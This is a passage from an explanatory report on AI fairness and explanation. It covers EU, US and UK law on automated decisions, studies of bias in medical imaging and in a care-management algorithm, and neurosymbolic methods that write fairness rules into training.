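The right covers only decisions that are made solely by automated means and significantly affect someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, however, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The right is also of limited use against discrimination. An honest explanation would have revealed whether the company used CK's sex, but if the score had disadvantaged women through their addresses or job histories, CK would have learned only about her own. The expert's list of other people's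 scores would have come closer to a test for bias, but it was meant to check the company's honesty.

### Separate duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats explanation and testing as separate obligations. Its rules for high-risk systems cover software that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or helps decide who gets public benefits. The Act calls whoever develops a system, or has it developed, the provider, and whoever uses it the deployer.

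| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 86 (explanation) | Deployer | Explain to an adversely affected person, on request, the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
| 13 (information) | Provider | Give deployers what they need to interpret the output and use it properly, including levels of accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups |
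| 10 (data) | Provider | Examine training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them |
| 15 (robustness) | Provider | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain them throughout the system's life |

Article 86 fills a gap in the GDPR because it also applies when an official makes the final decision on the basis of a system's output. It applies only where no other EU law provides a right to an explanation. It requires deployers to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so they may be able to comply without describing the model's internal calculation.

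An organisation cannot meet one of these duties by meeting another. The lender in the example could satisfy Article 86 with its 90 accurate letters, while the company that built its model broke Article 10 by never checking whether the data put women at a disadvantage. A bank that refused to tell applicants why it had rejected them would break Article 86 even if its model passed every test for bias and robustness.

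Developers often need to know who belongs to a disadvantaged group before they can correct a bias, as Alcarva's study illustrated. For this reason, Article 10 as adopted in 2024 also let providers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to correct bias, under strict conditions. But the Act does not specify which measure of fairness to use or how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring and recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other three, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it is unlikely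 to help many people before December 2027.

### The unfinished standard on bias

Companies will probably look to technical standards for what Article 10 means in practice. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting one called prEN 18283, on managing bias in AI systems. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, it covers bias in data and bias from other sources, such as algorithm design choices. Covering other sources is useful because a developer can introduce bias even with carefully checked data, for instance by setting the wrong threshold.

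The standard is still a draft. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, gives November 2024 as the start of the project and lists an English draft dated November 2026. In 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on AI standards by allowing a draft to skip the usual final vote if its consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the drafters would then address any comments in the next version.

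The standard must be both published and listed in the EU's official journal to have its full legal effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission will first review each standard against the Act. If the Commission approves and lists a standard, the law will presume that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers. Until prEN 18283 is listed, companies can use it as guidance but without this presumption.

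The draft's scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. That wording could leave companies a lot of freedom to decide which biases count, although the scope is not limited to such bias. A group that nobody thought to specify might get no protection, as happened to parents in Amsterdam. *Standardised bias?*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, questions whether leaving such decisions to standards bodies is feasible and legitimate, and discusses what it means for fundamental rights.

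### Reasons for refusal in American credit law

American lenders have had to give reasons for turning down credit applications since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), entitles a rejected applicant to a specific statement of the principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. It usually lists up to four factors, such as card balances that are too high compared with the applicant's credit limits. Unlike the GDPR right, this right covers decisions by loan officers as well as by software.

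The Apple Card inquiry shows how poor explanations can lead people to suspect bias. In November 2019 a software developer complained publicly that Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, had given him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. By his account, customer service could only blame the algorithm. Other couples reported similar differences, and New York's financial regulator investigated.

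The New York State Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state for its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It found no unlawful discrimination, intentional or in effect, because men and women with similar credit characteristics had received similar results. Spouses who share their finances can have different credit histories, for example if one has only ever used the other's card. The regulator still criticised poor customer service and a lack of transparency, which had undermined trust in the decisions.

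Better explanations might have prevented the dispute, but the regulator needed the applicants' data to settle it. The regulator compared men and women with similar credit characteristics, so its finding does not establish that the card's issuer approved both sexes at the same rate, or that those characteristics were unaffected by past discrimination.

### The end of the federal effects test in lending

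The regulator could look for discrimination "in effect" because the law then recognised it under Regulation B's effects test. A lending practice could be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate, if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and the lender could not justify it. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the effects-test wording had been in Regulation B since 1977. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

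The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, proposed removing the test in November 2025. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The final rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), came out on 22 April and took effect on 21 July 2026. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts lending programmes designed for disadvantaged groups, but it does not remove the duty to give reasons.

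The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) disagree about what Congress meant by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the 1970s. The CFPB maintains that the act prohibits only intentional discrimination, because "on the basis of" race or sex refers to the lender's reasons and not to the effects. The NCLC answers that Congress, the courts and regulators had consistently accepted the effects test for 50 years. Under that test, a lending practice can be illegal even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate.

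Two lawsuits seek to restore the test. The plaintiffs in the first, filed in May 2026, include companies that help lenders detect and reduce bias in their models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). These companies have a commercial interest in the outcome as well as expertise. In a later post, Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, which may well agree with the CFPB because ECOA lacks the phrases that usually support disparate-impact claims. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced the second lawsuit, which two community organisations filed in Massachusetts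 on 29 October. NCLC is among their lawyers.

For now, an American lender has to explain each refusal, but ECOA's regulation no longer holds it liable for unjustified differences between groups unless it intended them. A woman whom the hypothetical lender refused would still learn that her employment record was the reason. If she somehow discovered the gap in approvals between men and women, she could no longer use the effects test in Regulation B to challenge it. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that even before the new rule, the CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The agency is unlikely to find much evidence of that kind in a model that never uses sex as an input.

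KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) notes that the federal Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and state laws on disparate impact remain unchanged. Large lenders may therefore keep testing their models, but their legal duty to do so now depends more on the kind of loan and the state.

### Opacity and redress in Britain

The GDPR right and the AI Act's right to an explanation both depend on someone asking, which people can do only if they know a system was involved. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), a report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and that it is unclear why the systems produce the results they do. The committee heard of systems that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities, and of others that flagged workers for disciplinary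 action without reasonable cause.

The committee called British law on AI "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but none coordinates the other regulators, so some people have no means of redress. The committee asked for a dedicated AI law, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses, and the government had two months to respond. Its conclusions draw on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings, which are better evidence of which harms can occur than of how common they are.

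It also objected that the law lets powerful developers pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, although those organisations are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm. An employer can tell a worker how it used a score in a disciplinary decision, but if the score is biased, the employer may not have the data to discover this or the access to retrain the model.

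## Medical AI and the case for putting robustness first

Hospitals, like employers, buy models they cannot inspect or retrain. Doctors already use many treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and they trust a drug if it does well in trials. Some critics of explainable AI think doctors should decide whether to trust a diagnostic model in the same way.

Medical images suit the argument for putting robustness first. Rudin's claim that readable models are usually as accurate as black boxes is about data in well-organised tables, such as criminal records. An X-ray is a grid of pixels, and no one could interpret it using a short list of rules about individual pixels.

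### Why trials might count for more than reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still unsure why it helps. Their own judgement can be just as hard to explain. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may be relying on experience she can't put into words, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently.

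Treatments based on convincing explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Many had expected vitamins to protect against the disease, but the people who took them developed more lung cancer than the control group, and more of them died.

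The critics add that explanations of individual predictions are unreliable. In medical imaging, these are often heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the output most. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that, in one comparison, heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays. The comparison doesn't show whether the maps were inaccurate or the model relied on the wrong parts of the image, but either problem would mislead a doctor who used the map to find the disease.

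Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, make a more general objection. The program that produces the explanation is usually opaque too, so a doctor who doubts the model has no better reason to believe the explanation. This objection applies to post-hoc methods but not to interpretable models. Even for post-hoc methods, if a good record can justify trusting a black box, it can also justify trusting a program that explains one, and researchers can test explanation methods empirically, as Balagopalan and colleagues did.

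Durán and Jongsma call their alternative computational reliabilism. Its central idea is that a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. For a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, the evidence could be of four kinds:

- verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data
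- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on a quirk in how someone built the model
- the past successes and failures of similar programs
- the judgement of medical experts

They also suggest adding transparency to this list, and at one point call it necessary but not sufficient for establishing reliability. This is hard to reconcile with their main claim that reliabilism does not require transparency. Their paper also shows how a system's reputation can be accepted in place of validation. A footnote describes COMPAS as "highly accurate", although it had barely outperformed untrained participants.

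Putting validation first would mean treating a model much like a drug. Regulators would approve it for specific uses, developers would test it on data from several populations and compare it with current care in trials, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards. If a readable model detected 85 of every 100 cancers and a black box detected 90, a hospital that insisted on the readable one would miss five more. But this assumes the black box keeps its advantage at that hospital and for every group of patients.

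### What a reliable model leaves undecided

Durán and Jongsma accept that a doctor can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. Suppose a reliable model predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both put safety first and believe the prediction, so a more accurate model would not settle their disagreement.

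In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this argument compelling but "still see reasons for fear". They discuss the gap between justified belief and justified action, and mention worries that black boxes prevent accountability and make bias harder to detect. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma write that several commentators questioned reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

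On accountability, Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them and are still responsible for the results. The comparison is imperfect because a scanner produces an image for the doctor to interpret, while a diagnostic model does some of the interpreting. A doctor who can't see why the model reached a diagnosis can still check it against symptoms and other tests, but may have little to say to a patient who asks what went wrong.

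Patients may also want reasons before they agree to treatment. A model that ranks treatments by survival time could steer a patient towards a longer life when she would rather suffer less. Durán and Jongsma answer that the problem is a lack of choice, not opacity. The system could list several treatments with their risks, and the doctor could explain the treatments instead of the algorithm. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. If they are right, patients may be owed reasons that a heat map or a list of importance scores does not provide.

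Explanations may still help doctors. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' working knowledge of a black box, increase the combined accuracy of doctors and AI, and help doctors justify their decisions. The experiments with loans and biographies give reason to test the accuracy claim in each setting before relying on it.

The best argument for readable models is that they can reveal errors that ordinary validation would miss. Rich Caruana, who helped develop the method Amsterdam used, worked with colleagues on predicting deaths from pneumonia. The most accurate model, a neural network, gave people with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. This matched the data, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they were treated more aggressively. But a hospital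 that used the score to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma.

Testing the network on new patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed its prediction, because those patients would have received the same care. In a readable model, a doctor can see that asthma lowers the score and recognise the mistake. Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model whose weight for asthma they could correct.

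Defenders of validation reply that the network correctly predicted what happens under normal care, and that the mistake would be using it to answer a different question. They say a hospital should validate the decision it plans to make. They are right about the cause of the problem, but a trial of sending patients home could harm some of them before it revealed the fault, whereas reading one weight takes almost no effort. Reading the weights can also miss errors. Doctors would notice the asthma error because they already know that asthma is dangerous, but other patients also receive care that the records do not fully describe, and the weights this distorts may look reasonable.

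### Race in an X-ray

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally believed they could not do themselves. The study used chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients in three datasets, along with smaller collections of other scans. The AUC for chest X-rays was between 0.91 and 0.99 (0.5 is chance), including on datasets not used in training.

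The researchers then tried to find out how the networks did it.

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, removed | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Disease alone | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52 to 0.55 |

None of the obvious cues worked nearly as well as the whole image. In most cases a network could do almost as well with one ninth of the X-ray, and networks still performed well on images so heavily filtered that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays. Heat maps did not help, because they highlighted no consistent region. When the researchers covered the highlighted regions, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75. This result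 fits the researchers' account less well, and disease may matter more than the table suggests.

A network that can learn to detect race does not necessarily use race when it looks for disease. Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to detect race, and they acknowledge that they did not establish any new disparities. Yet they write that models "appear to make use of this capability". Their experiments don't show that, although earlier studies they cite had found that models for reading chest X-rays performed unequally by race.

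The ability to predict race may not extend to every kind of scan either. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models accurately predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well to other institutions. The models seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

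Fairness through unawareness is especially hard to achieve with images. A lender can delete the column for sex from its data, even if proxies remain, but an X-ray has no column for race to delete. Gichoya and colleagues did not discover which cues the networks used to identify race, but they still recommend recording patients' self-reported race and testing performance by race, sex and age.

### Fair in Boston, unfair elsewhere

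In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use such information when they diagnose disease, and whether a model that is fair at one hospital stays fair at another. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, then tested them on five other datasets, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The six datasets together contained about 854,000 images.

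Each model checked X-rays for an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or the absence of any disease. The researchers defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients whom the model missed. They compared Black with white patients, women with men, Black women with white men, and people aged 80 to 100 with people aged 18 to 40.

Before any correction, the models showed gaps for all of these comparisons in Boston, and the gap between age groups was as large as 30 percentage points. To measure how much each model had learned about group membership, the researchers froze its internal representation of the image and trained a simple second model to predict the patient's group from it. Models whose representations allowed more accurate predictions usually had larger fairness gaps, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five cases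 the paper highlights. This is consistent with models using group membership as a shortcut to a diagnosis, though a correlation can't prove it.

The gaps were fairly easy to reduce in Boston. Adversarial training was one effective method. It works like the debiasing in Alcarva's study of loans but targets the model's internal representation instead of its output. Such methods closed the 20-point gap between old and young patients for enlarged hearts, with little loss of accuracy. But for X-rays that showed no disease, models with smaller gaps were less evenly calibrated across groups, a conflict between measures like the one over COMPAS.

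A model's fairness in Boston was a poor guide to its fairness elsewhere. In all 16 combinations of diagnosis and group that the researchers considered, models that were more accurate in Boston also tended to be more accurate on the outside data. Fairness followed the same pattern strongly in some combinations, such as fluid around the lungs and age (a correlation of 0.98). But in five, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak.

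The paper explains how this can happen with a simple formula:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + (increase in errors for group 1 − increase in errors for group 2)

One model, trained in California to recognise X-rays without disease, wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at almost the same rate there. On the Boston data, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 points for men, which opened a gap of about 3 points. Smart Check's bias may have reversed between its two trials partly because its applicants had also changed.

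A hospital usually has to choose a model before it knows how the model will perform on its own patients. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight ways of choosing one using only the Boston data, and checked the results in 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and group. Choosing models that had learned the least about group membership led to smaller fairness gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training did better than the other training methods.

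This doesn't necessarily contradict Gichoya and colleagues, who doubted that developers could remove race from medical images. They blurred, filtered and covered parts of the images, while adversarial training leaves the images unchanged and discourages the model from storing information about race. It can be useful without removing every trace of that information.

The evidence is thinner for race than for age and sex. Only the Californian dataset, among the outside datasets, recorded race, so only 8 of the 42 combinations involved it. The paper also reports a probability below 10⁻⁹⁰ that chance alone would produce the advantage of choosing models that had learned little about groups. Forty-two combinations are too few to produce such a small figure. The researchers appear to have calculated it from 1,000 random resamples of their results, which exaggerates how certain the finding is.

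Removing information about groups is not always right either. Yang and colleagues note that sex, for instance, directly affects the risk of breast cancer. A model that ignored sex might treat women and men more alike but diagnose them less well.

### Three kinds of stability

Claims that a medical model is robust often refer only to its average accuracy. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports that the specificity of models, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell by up to 24 percent when researchers tested them on outside data. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients detected, stayed above 85 percent in most of these tests. Neither figure measures whether the errors fell mainly on one group.

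An invented example shows the difference. Three models screen for the same disease at two hospitals, each with equal numbers of sick men and women. The table shows the share of sick patients each model misses.

| | Men, first hospital | Women, first hospital | Men, second hospital | Women, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 10% | 6% | 14% |
| Model B | 10% | 10% | 18% | 18% |
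| Model C | 5% | 15% | 5% | 15% |

Model A misses 10 percent of sick patients at both hospitals, so its average looks stable, but it has become unfair to women. Model B remains equal between the sexes but misses nearly twice as many sick patients. Model C's error rates for each sex do not change, but at both hospitals it is three times as likely to miss a sick woman as a sick man. Critics who want a system that works reliably for every group should therefore ask for error rates that are stable within each group, low, and reasonably equal across groups.

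Regulators do not always require evidence of this. Yang and colleagues reported in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not require developers to test clinical AI on outside data and relied on the developers' own assessments. Yang and colleagues recommended monitoring a model's overall performance and its performance in each group after a hospital starts using it. In the EU, the AI Act's duty to report on performance for particular groups will not cover AI in medical devices until August 2028.

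### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

A model can pass all of these tests and still be unfair because it predicts the wrong outcome. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so many use commercial algorithms to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

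Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of the most widely used algorithms at a large academic hospital. They used the scores and health records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme, and asked family doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

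Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because access to care was unequal. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 percent more active conditions than white patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12 percent more ($8,442 against $7,540).

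The choice of target matters even when the prediction is perfect. Suppose a white patient has four chronic conditions and will cost $25,000 next year, while a Black patient has five and will cost only $22,000 because she has trouble getting appointments. An algorithm that correctly predicts cost gives the last available place to the white patient, but one that correctly predicts the number of conditions gives it to the Black patient.

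To estimate how this bias affected the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated an algorithm without it. They took the white patient just above the threshold and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation measures how far the scores departed from equal treatment of equally sick people, but it does not predict the effect of the company training a new model on illness instead of cost.

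Most of the checks in this debate could have missed the problem. A seller could have shown that the algorithm predicted costs accurately for both races at other hospitals. A faithful explanation of a patient's score might have listed earlier bills and hospital stays, which are sensible predictors of cost. A test of demographic parity would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up about 12 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of those automatically selected, so the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. The test would have made the algorithm look generous to Black patients because it doesn't compare how ill the two groups were.

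The researchers found the bias through that comparison, which they could make because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it was designed to predict and the patients' later health. They point out that outsiders rarely get this much access to a commercial algorithm. Disclosure therefore mattered. Even someone who knew only that the score predicted cost could have asked whether cost was a good measure of need, much as a reader of ProPublica's study can ask whether an arrest is a good measure of crime.

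Causal models, which represent how one factor affects another, offer another kind of explanation that might have raised the question earlier. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus recommend them in an essay that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in their course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A causal diagram of this case would have arrows to cost from both illness and access to care, showing that low spending does not always mean good health. Such a diagram explains where the data come from rather than how the algorithm uses them. Kusner and Loftus caution that data alone usually cannot identify the right causal model, so developers also need experiments and expert knowledge.

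The pneumonia case is stronger evidence for explaining the model itself. Like the care-management algorithm, the pneumonia model predicted an outcome correctly, and the danger was in treating that outcome as a measure of need. But a doctor could notice the danger in the pneumonia model from a single strange weight, whereas the care-management algorithm's weights could all have been sensible.

Comparing scores with health still means deciding how to measure health. A count of chronic conditions gives heart failure no more weight than high blood pressure. It also leaves out undiagnosed illnesses, which are probably more common among people with poor access to care, so it may understate Black patients' needs too. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also used laboratory results and vital signs, and found more evidence of uncontrolled illness among Black patients than among white patients with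 the same score.

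## Writing fairness into neurosymbolic systems

A developer who knows that medical bills understate Black patients' needs has no simple way to put that knowledge into a neural network. The network learns from the records, so the developer has to alter the records or the training procedure. Neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, offer a more direct way. The developer writes the knowledge, or a definition of fairness, as a logical statement that other people can read and dispute, and the network learns the rest from data.

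Kestel and Kern (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Architectures for Algorithmic Fairness*, see a practical advantage for public agencies in expressing fairness in a logical language. Many methods of correcting bias build in one definition of fairness, so an agency whose policy changes may need a new method. With a logical language, it could instead add or delete a statement. Kestel and Kern knew of only four studies that explicitly used neurosymbolic models to reduce bias. Three write a definition of fairness into the training. The fourth, ProbLog4Fairness, describes how the data became biased.

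### Turning a fairness rule into a number

In *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021) argue that tools such as SHAP can reveal unfairness but cannot remove it. They use Logic Tensor Networks (LTNs), in which every statement has a truth value between 0 and 1 that training can gradually increase.

Suppose a network predicts loan defaults. Its output for an applicant x, such as 0.8, is the truth value of the statement D(x), "x will default". A fairness rule might cover every woman x and every man y of the same credit quality:

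D(x) ↔ D(y)

This means that x will default if and only if y will. If the network outputs a for person x and b for person y, the statement "if x defaults, then y defaults" has the truth value 1 − a + ab. The double arrow combines this statement with its reverse, usually by multiplying their truth values.

| Output for the woman | Output for the man | Truth value of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.41 |
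| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule is truer in the second row than in the first because the outputs are equal. The network also treats the two people identically in the third row, but the rule scores only 0.56 there because this arithmetic also rewards confident predictions. Someone who read the rule as an English sentence would not expect that. *Declarative Encoding of Fairness in Logic Tensor Networks* (Greco, Alberici and colleagues, 2023) used LTNs to pursue demographic parity and found that the results depended heavily on which arithmetic stood for "if" and "for every". A readable rule therefore does not fully determine what the network will learn.

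The phrase "for every" requires a way to combine the truth values of many pairs. If t is the truth value for one pair, a standard formula is:

truth of the whole rule = 1 − (average of (1 − t)^p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. A larger p gives more weight to the worst violations. For three pairs with truth values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the rule's score is 0.70 when p is 1 and 0.44 when p is 5.

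The developer also writes accuracy as rules: D(x) should be true of everyone who defaulted and false of everyone who did not. Training adjusts the network to raise the combined truth value of all the rules. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez repeat this in a cycle:

1. Train the network on the accuracy rules alone.
2. Calculate the truth value of a fairness rule on the data, and use SHAP to look for inputs that affect women and men differently.
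3. If the truth value is below a chosen threshold, or SHAP reveals something unacceptable, add a fairness rule.
4. Continue training from the saved network, and check again.

### What the fairness rules achieved

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez first tried this on simulated credit data. They made creditworthiness independent of sex, then introduced reporting errors that distorted the women's records. SHAP showed the resulting disparity. They divided women and men into five bands by true credit quality and added a rule for each band requiring the same prediction for both sexes. Their measure of the disparity fell from 0.64 to less than 0.001.

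This near-perfect result depended on knowing everyone's true credit quality, which a real lender does not know. A second experiment, on real records about income, credit and reoffending, used a substitute. It ranked the members of each group by the network's own predictions and divided each ranking into fifths. The rules then required the network to treat, for example, the riskiest fifth of women like the riskiest fifth of men.

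That substitute makes a strong assumption, because matching the groups fifth by fifth pushes their predictions towards the same distribution, whatever their base rates. In the COMPAS records, where Black defendants had the higher base rate, the rules would pair people with different recorded risks. This makes sense if the difference comes from biased policing, but the rules provide no evidence that it does.

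The networks met the thresholds for the chosen fairness measures on all three datasets and were on average 7.1 percent more accurate than another method that also built fairness into the training of a neural network. But Wagner and d'Avila Garcez measured the unfairness directly rather than using explanations to find it, because the bias in these datasets was already well known.

Kestel and Kern tested whether expressing a fairness requirement in logic makes a difference. They trained a network to predict which low-income Americans had public health insurance, then trained it further to give the same prediction when someone's recorded race changed. One version expressed this requirement as an LTN rule and another as an ordinary mathematical penalty.

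| | Accuracy | Racial gap in positive predictions | Racial gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 79.1% | 13.0 points | 9.1 points |
| LTN rule | 79.2% | 8.8 points | 4.5 points |
| Ordinary penalty | 79.4% | 9.1 points | 4.7 points |

The two versions did almost equally well. Kestel and Kern argue that the advantage of logic is convenience, since an official could add a requirement without working out the statistics behind it. That may matter a great deal to an agency, but making a policy easier to state doesn't show that the result is fairer.

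### Rules about what would have happened

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group and everything influenced by their group had changed too. Checking this for a woman applying to law school means estimating the grades and test scores she would have had as a man. Changing only a person's recorded race is a less demanding test because it leaves every proxy for race unchanged.

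In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness*, Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues (2026) wrote this requirement as an LTN rule, D(x) ↔ D(x′), where x′ is the counterfactual version of x. They also tried separate rules for subgroups, such as Black women. They used a program to estimate the counterfactuals from the data and a causal diagram.

The table compares their results with those of a simpler method, which trains an ordinary network on the real and counterfactual records together. "Difference" is the average squared difference between the predictions for a person's real and counterfactual records, so a lower value is fairer.

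| | Income data: accuracy | Income data: difference by sex | COMPAS data: accuracy | COMPAS data: difference by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rules only | 78.2% | 0.160 | 67.1% | 0.156 |
| One fairness rule added | 75.8% | 0.065 | 67.5% | 0.047 |
| Subgroup fairness rules added | 81.2% | 0.055 | 65.1% | 0.045 |
| Simpler method | 82.5% | 0.074 | 66.1% | 0.072 |

The rules made the predictions fairer by this measure, although the simpler method achieved most of the improvement and was the most accurate on the income data. None of the methods eliminated the difference. If the COMPAS predictions are yes-or-no answers, a difference of 0.047 means changing a defendant's race would still change the prediction for nearly one person in twenty.

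All of these figures also depend on the causal diagram and on how the counterfactuals were generated, and nobody can observe what a woman's test scores would have been had she been a man. When Heilmann and colleagues used a different program to generate the counterfactuals for the income data, the fairness rule reduced the difference only from 0.231 to 0.200.

The study has one of the better examples of an explanation leading to a correction. The researchers looked for features that people cannot reasonably change, such as age or marital status, where a change would have reversed unfavourable predictions more often in one group than in another. In the COMPAS data, they found this imbalance for age among Black defendants. They added a rule that age should not affect those defendants' predictions, and the overall difference by race fell from 0.047 to 0.032.

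The correction lowered accuracy from 67.5 to 64.5 percent and increased the imbalance for other features, especially the number of prior offences. In one run on the income data, the researchers added three such rules one after another. The average difference fell from 0.063 to 0.050, but the difference for the worst-off subgroup rose from 0.073 to 0.139. The explanations helped the researchers find specific problems that a general rule had missed, but correcting them one at a time could make things worse for others.

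### Writing down how the data became biased

Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, avoid choosing a fairness measure for training. They ask the developer to describe what went wrong with the data, in a programming language called ProbLog that attaches probabilities to logical rules. One of their examples concerns loan officers who discriminate against people from poor neighbourhoods:

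`0.21 :: neg_bias(X) :- poor_neighborhood(X).`

In English, an applicant from a poor neighbourhood has a 21 percent chance of facing a negative bias. Under a second rule, people get a loan if they can repay it and do not face this bias. The full example also allows for random mistakes, which the calculation below leaves out.

Suppose 80 percent of applicants from a poor neighbourhood would repay, and loan officers wrongly reject 21 percent of those. The records then show approvals for 0.80 × 0.79 = 63.2 percent of applicants. An ordinary network trained on these records would learn to approve about 63 percent, repeating the officers' bias.

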